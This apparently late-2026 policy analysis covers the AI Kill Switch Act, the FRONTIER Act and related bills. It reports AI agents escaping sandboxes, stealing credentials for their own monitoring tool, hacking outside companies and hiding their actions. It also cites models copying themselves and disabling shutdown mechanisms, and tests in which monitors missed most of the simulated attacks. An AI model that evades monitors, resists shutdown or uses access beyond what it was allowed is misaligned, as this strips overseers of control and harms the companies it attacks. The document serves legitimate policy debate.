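Rozenshtein argues that if the government is going to switch models on and off, Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process. Lieu makes much the same case for his bill. Both are right that the government acted in June without a specific law. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, noted that the same technique for getting around safeguards worked on other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, yet Commerce imposed no similar controls on them. Written criteria would make such unequal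 treatment easier to challenge.

The bill meets Rozenshtein's test only in part, because DHS would be the first to review its own orders, and those orders would have no end date. Shortly before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a government power to block dangerous models, based on outside assessment and with protections against political favouritism. Requiring an independent technical finding and an early court hearing would bring the bill closer to his proposal. An administration could still avoid the bill's safeguards by using export controls instead.

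### What happens to everyone else who uses the model?

CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* warned that the bill would build a point of failure into banks, power grids and water systems as they come to depend on AI agents. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device the NSA developed in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in it the next year. The article also predicted that foreign governments would avoid American agents if the companies behind them had to keep a remote off switch.

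The comparison is weak because a company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off, as Anthropic did in June. The bill would require companies to keep that ability, without giving the government direct access to the controls. But a fast, central shutdown tool would be an attractive target. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents stole credentials for the company's own monitoring tool. An agent that gained similar access to a shutdown tool could try to disable it, or use it to cut off legitimate users.

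The Washington Examiner article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) also argues against a kill switch. It opens with an imagined AI that attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people trying to stop it. The International Center for Law & Economics, which lists the article as the work of an affiliate, summarised its message as "good science fiction makes for bad policy". In the real July attack, agents did compromise the systems around them. A shutdown method that relies on those systems may therefore fail, which is a reason to keep it separate from them.

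The effect on users depends on what DHS orders. In July, shutting down the research model would have affected only a few OpenAI staff. Shutting down GPT-5.6 Sol everywhere would have cut off the public over something a less restricted copy did in a test. A proportionate order would have stopped the test and left the public version running. The draft permits such a narrow order but does not guarantee backup systems for users.

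TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* advised businesses to address possible shutdowns in their contracts with AI suppliers, whether or not the bill becomes law. This is sensible because the June directive interrupted Anthropic's service even though no kill switch act was in force.

More precise controls are also becoming available. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) described a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can stop a single request, agent or account and block the credentials the agent needs. Such controls would reduce disruption to other users. But they would not have solved the whole problem in July, because agents were using passwords stolen from Hugging Face, and OpenAI could not cancel those passwords.

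### Copies that the switch cannot reach

Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy that the developer cannot shut down. Hugging Face relied on this when it used GLM-5.2. According to Lawfare, Chinese models with public weights handled less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024. By 2026 they accounted for about 61% of usage among its top models.

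Lieu has argued that closed models are the urgent problem because they were the ones already breaking into other companies. That was a reasonable priority in August, and the July models never left OpenAI's control. But focusing on closed models leaves out a growing share of AI use that American developers couldn't shut down.

A closed model could also escape this control by copying itself. Semafor noted that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable shutdown mechanisms. This is why some of the bill's supporters, such as ControlAI, want more than an off switch. Lieu promised a stricter bill on testing models before release, according to The Next Web.

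Controls built into chips could stop some of these copies. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed advanced chips that would need a valid licence to run. Axios reported that existing versions would need stronger protection against tampering, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate. Even then, older chips would keep working without a licence.

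### What other remedies would have done

Containment standards would have had the best chance of protecting Hugging Face, because they can work even when staff do not recognise a danger. In July, OpenAI's network controls blocked direct internet access but not the route through the package server. The company has since barred high-risk tests from indirect access as well, and now runs them inside two independent layers of network isolation. If a rule had required these measures in June, the agents would probably have had to defeat several barriers at once.

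No standard could guarantee success, since OpenAI had tested its old sandbox too. The CyberScoop article also criticized CAISI for not finishing its security standards for agents, so Congress could not simply have made existing standards mandatory.

Monitoring of internal use might also have stopped the attack. If OpenAI is right that its current system would have given more than a day's warning, the new 30-minute rule should have left enough time to pause the tests. The rule is essential because better monitoring does little good if staff see what is happening and let it continue, as they did on 27 June.

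Other evidence suggests that monitoring will miss some attacks. Axios reported that Anthropic tested its monitors ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitors missed 20 of the attacks in all ten tests and caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, while the July agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI's estimate may therefore be realistic for July but too optimistic for agents that hide their intentions better.

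Outside audits would have helped only if someone had to act on them. In May, METR published a report on AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including sandbox escapes and attempts to hide what they had done. This warning did not prevent the July attack. An auditor with the power to require repairs would have had a better chance of preventing it.

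Testing before release would have done less, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. Senator Warner's bill, introduced on the day of OpenAI's disclosure, would establish such tests, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). The CyberScoop article recommended mandatory red-teaming, but without better containment this could mean more tests like the one that went wrong. The article also favoured clear legal liability, which might have made OpenAI more cautious about restarting on 7 July. However, Hugging Face would have received compensation only after the damage.

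A rule about restarting tests would have addressed that decision. OpenAI says it is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Congress could require an independent check before a company resumes tests in which agents broke out of their environment. In July, the check would have had to cover both whether the server was working again and how the agents were communicating. The check would have delayed OpenAI's research, but the company was about to put similar agents back on the same tests while the people leading its response did not know about the message board.

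## How has the bill fared in Congress since July 2026?

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, four months after Lieu and Moran introduced it, and it will almost certainly lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The sponsors' case has grown stronger since they introduced the bill, because three more AI companies have confirmed that their models broke into real systems. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which improves the chances of a new version, though President Trump could veto it.

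### Four months in committee

The committee does not appear to have held a hearing on the bill or voted on it. Lieu's July announcement names only one other sponsor, Moran, and no senator appears to have introduced a companion bill, which would let both chambers work on the same text at once. Late in a session, when there is little time for debate, a small bill often passes only as part of a larger one that Congress has to finish. Neither sponsor appears to have announced an attempt to attach the bill to a larger one.

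On 18 November the committee heard from Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin and Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, who would both have a role in any shutdown order. That week officials also faced the more immediate problem of outages at Microsoft, CNN and the Federal Aviation Administration, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). Clayton said investigators had ruled out a cyberattack.

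Other AI safety bills were stuck too, so the bill's slow progress is weak evidence about its merits. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that none had a critical mass of support. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-police" and that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect any AI proposal to reach a vote. That same day, Lieu urged colleagues to support his bill.

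The Senate blocked a similar bill that month, Giella reported, although the sponsor's party controlled the chamber. The AI Emergency Button Act, introduced by Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, would have required developers to build in a way for humans to shut their systems down in an emergency.

Critics have also called kill switch proposals political theatre, with technical and liability problems still unsolved, according to a 23 October article included on *Artificial Intelligence*, a news page kept by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates argued for mandatory monitoring instead, saying models were not yet at the point where they "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". OpenAI's agents did take over computers at two companies in July, but OpenAI could still shut the models down once it knew what they were doing.

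### Lieu's push for a vote before January

Lieu has tried to get the bill passed in the weeks since the election. On 9 November he told Bloomberg Government that it was a "common sense idea" and that Congress could pass it in a lame-duck session, according to Broadband Breakfast. On 18 November House Democrats elected him caucus chair by acclamation.

The promotion doesn't help much before January, because Republicans still decide which bills reach the House floor. Johnson's comments in September give little reason to think he would bring this one up for a vote. Even if the House passed it in December, the Senate would have to do the same within days or weeks.

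There may still be a tactical reason to hurry. Trump might find it easier to sign a bill from a Republican Congress, with a Republican co-sponsor, than one from a Democratic Congress next year. Lieu does not appear to have made this argument publicly. But Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a supporter of the bill, told Newsweek on 19 November that he hoped Democrats would advance the AI Kill Switch Act and Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act in the next Congress.

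Lieu was due to speak again on 1 December at a conference in Washington on broadband and AI in the next Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Joins 7-Member Congressional Lineup* (2026). News outlets do not appear to have widely reported what he said there.

### From one incident to several

In July the sponsors had one example of a model attacking a real company. By the end of September they had several, from four developers:

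- **Anthropic, 30 July to 9 September:** The company disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests.
- **Meta, August:** CNN reported that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing.
- **Google, September:** The Indian Express reported that Gemini had hacked three companies.
- **OpenAI, 25 September:** The company disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. In one case they used logins they had found online to collect Census Bureau data. OpenAI said none of these cases was a breach, and the agencies said the agents had not reached any non-public data.

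Rep. Ted Lieu began citing a wider pattern of incidents almost immediately. On CNBC on 6 August, he spoke of hacks of "other companies". On 29 September, three House Democrats who lead the party's work on AI, apparently including Lieu, asked five technology chief executives about "the growing number of incidents", according to Lieu's office.

An opinion article on the office's page, dated 25 September, goes further. It describes an imaginary company selling helpful robots that are also "depraved", because they learned from everything humanity has produced, including torture and criminal hacking, and carry out tasks without moral principles. This argument is about how developers make all of these models, so it doesn't depend on what went wrong at OpenAI.

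The later incidents weaken the objection to the sponsors' July case that OpenAI was simply careless. They don't rule it out, because several companies may have been careless in similar ways. Anthropic's models, for example, had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Still, the Hugging Face attack is harder to treat as a freak event now that models from three other developers have also attacked real systems. By 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) was attributing "unauthorized cyberattacks" to advanced models in general.

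The same incidents make the bill's main weakness more serious. The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases all began in tests, so the testing exclusion could keep them outside both the reporting duty and the government's shutdown power. Most of the strongest evidence for the bill now comes from events it might not cover. The Census Bureau case could fall outside the exclusion, but only if the agents were doing something other than a structured test.

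### The FRONTIER Act

On the same day, 23 July, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill's main rival, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone version of part of the Great American AI Act, a much broader draft the two had released in June. The FRONTIER Act started with five co-sponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

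Lieu and Moran's bill focuses on what happens after something has gone wrong, while the FRONTIER Act is mostly about letting the government and the public see what developers are doing beforehand. Any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing would have to publish information about it and report serious incidents. Larger developers would also need a published safety plan and an independent audit every year. The very largest, probably about five companies, would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously.

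The FRONTIER Act would probably have required OpenAI to report its agents' escape as a "critical safety incident", because the bill's loss-of-control clause makes no exception for tests and sets no minimum amount of harm. The bill does not define loss of control, so a developer could argue that a model still running on the developer's own computers was never out of control. But OpenAI would find that hard to argue about agents that had taken over a server meant to contain them.

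The deadline is also much shorter, at 72 hours instead of 15 days. If the 72 hours had started on 27 June, when OpenAI's responders worked out what the agents were doing, a report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. That report might not have achieved much, because the bill requires few details, gives the government no power to investigate a report, and does not require officials to act on one.

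The FRONTIER Act has its own kill switch, which would be harder to use. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use only after finding an imminent risk of a catastrophe. That means a single incident causing at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The known facts of the July attack fall far short of that threshold. Unlike the Lieu–Moran bill, the FRONTIER Act explicitly covers internal use.

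| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Department in charge | Homeland Security | Commerce |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Escape from a test | Probably excluded | Probably reportable |
| Regular outside audits | None | Yearly for larger developers |
| Condition for a shutdown order | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent risk of catastrophe |
| Length of an order | No limit stated | 45 days at first, then 90, renewable only on a new finding |
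| Maximum fine for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day |

The two bills conflict as written. The FRONTIER Act would make an order from the Commerce Department the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict an advanced model because of catastrophic risk. The Lieu–Moran bill would give DHS a separate power over some of the same dangers. To pass both, Congress would have to decide which department was in charge. Trahan wants it to be Commerce. At an event on 15 September, she said her bill would put AI safety there, "out in the open where the public can see it", and not inside the national security apparatus, Roll Call reported.

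Her remark applies even more to Senator Warner's July proposal to have the NSA test the most powerful models before release. The NSA has the expertise to judge how well a model can attack computers, but its work is largely secret.

### The fight over state laws

The FRONTIER Act has run into trouble over preemption, the power of Congress to override state laws. The June draft would have stopped states from regulating AI model development for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

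The July bill is narrower and would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosing risks, outside audits and reporting incidents. In September, Roll Call was still describing a three-year override, but that appears to come from the June draft. Not everyone was satisfied with the change, because the July version would still displace state laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois.

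Rep. Ted Lieu accepts that Congress may override state laws, but objects to how this bill does it. In December 2025 he said that federal rules could replace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard". In a July interview with The Hill, he praised Obernolte and Trahan's draft but called it "a little dangerous to have a ceiling rather than a floor", according to his office. Under a ceiling, unlike a floor, states could not pass stricter laws than the federal one, so the rules would stay as Congress wrote them until Congress changed them. Lieu worried that nobody knows what AI will look like in two or three years.

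By September, Lieu seems to have wanted the FRONTIER Act to move forward anyway. An article on his office's page, dated 16 September, reports that a key House Democrat working on the party's AI plans had called for a committee to consider a bipartisan bill on the most advanced models but had not endorsed it. The article's summary names neither the Democrat nor the bill, but the description fits Lieu and the FRONTIER Act. In his Bloomberg Government interview on 9 November, he said he would reject a federal ceiling.

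Ten days later, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would give him much of what he wanted. It would override weaker state laws and keep more protective ones, "to create a federal floor". By late November she had not released the bill's text, according to Broadband Breakfast. The outline came from her office, and Obernolte's agreement matters because one aim of their bill, according to Ripon Advance, is to avoid a patchwork of state rules. A floor would leave much of that patchwork in place.

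Lieu has also started drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, which would set a federal floor. He could end up competing with Trahan, or the two could write a single Democratic bill. Lieu and Obernolte previously worked together on the House AI task force, which produced 85 recommendations in December 2024. Obernolte then asked Republican leaders for a special committee to turn recommendations into legislation.

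### Other bills competing for attention

Several other members have proposals for part of the same problem. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct NIST to write standards for tracking agents, verifying who built them and withdrawing their access. Such standards could have helped Hugging Face, which did not know for a week whose agents had attacked it. But agents that steal passwords and hide their activity are unlikely to carry accurate identification.

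Hawley and Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally and wanted a firmer process. John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, was working on another AI bill with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not released it by mid-September, and Thune was unsure whether it would gain support.

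Members of Congress have introduced many AI safety bills, which shows their interest but also divides it. The sponsors disagree about which department should be in charge and whether to begin with testing, audits or emergency powers. The kill switch is one of the easiest ideas to explain, which may help Lieu and Moran, but voters' support for it will not settle those disagreements.

### The new Congress and the president

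Having to reintroduce the bill in January would not be much of a setback for Lieu and Moran, since it has made no progress. They could also use the opportunity to rewrite the testing exclusion. They might also address models that anyone can download, which the current bill would not affect. In August, Lieu did not rule out including those models in an "alert system" later, according to his office.

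The new Democratic majority will be much more receptive. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats are planning many bills on AI and data centres, after the Republican-led Congress declined to pass restrictions. Democrats will chair the committees, and Lieu will be part of the leadership that sets the House's agenda. However, Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported on 20 November that Senate Democrats were still debating the best way to act quickly.

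The biggest obstacle will be the White House. NPR's *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) predicted stiff opposition from the administration, which has a hands-off AI policy. Before the midterms, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Overriding a veto would almost certainly require many Republican votes, so Moran's support is still valuable even though his party will be in the minority.

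Trump's statements on AI regulation have been inconsistent. On 14 September he called fears about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, which contradicts the sponsors' main argument for their bill. In early November, Reuters reported him saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

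Supporters could present the Lieu–Moran bill to Trump as a guardrail, since it would not require the government to approve a model before release, and Lieu says it would not slow development. It would also give Trump's administration a new power over AI companies. But a president who believes he already has enough power over those companies has little reason to sign a law that sets conditions on using that power.
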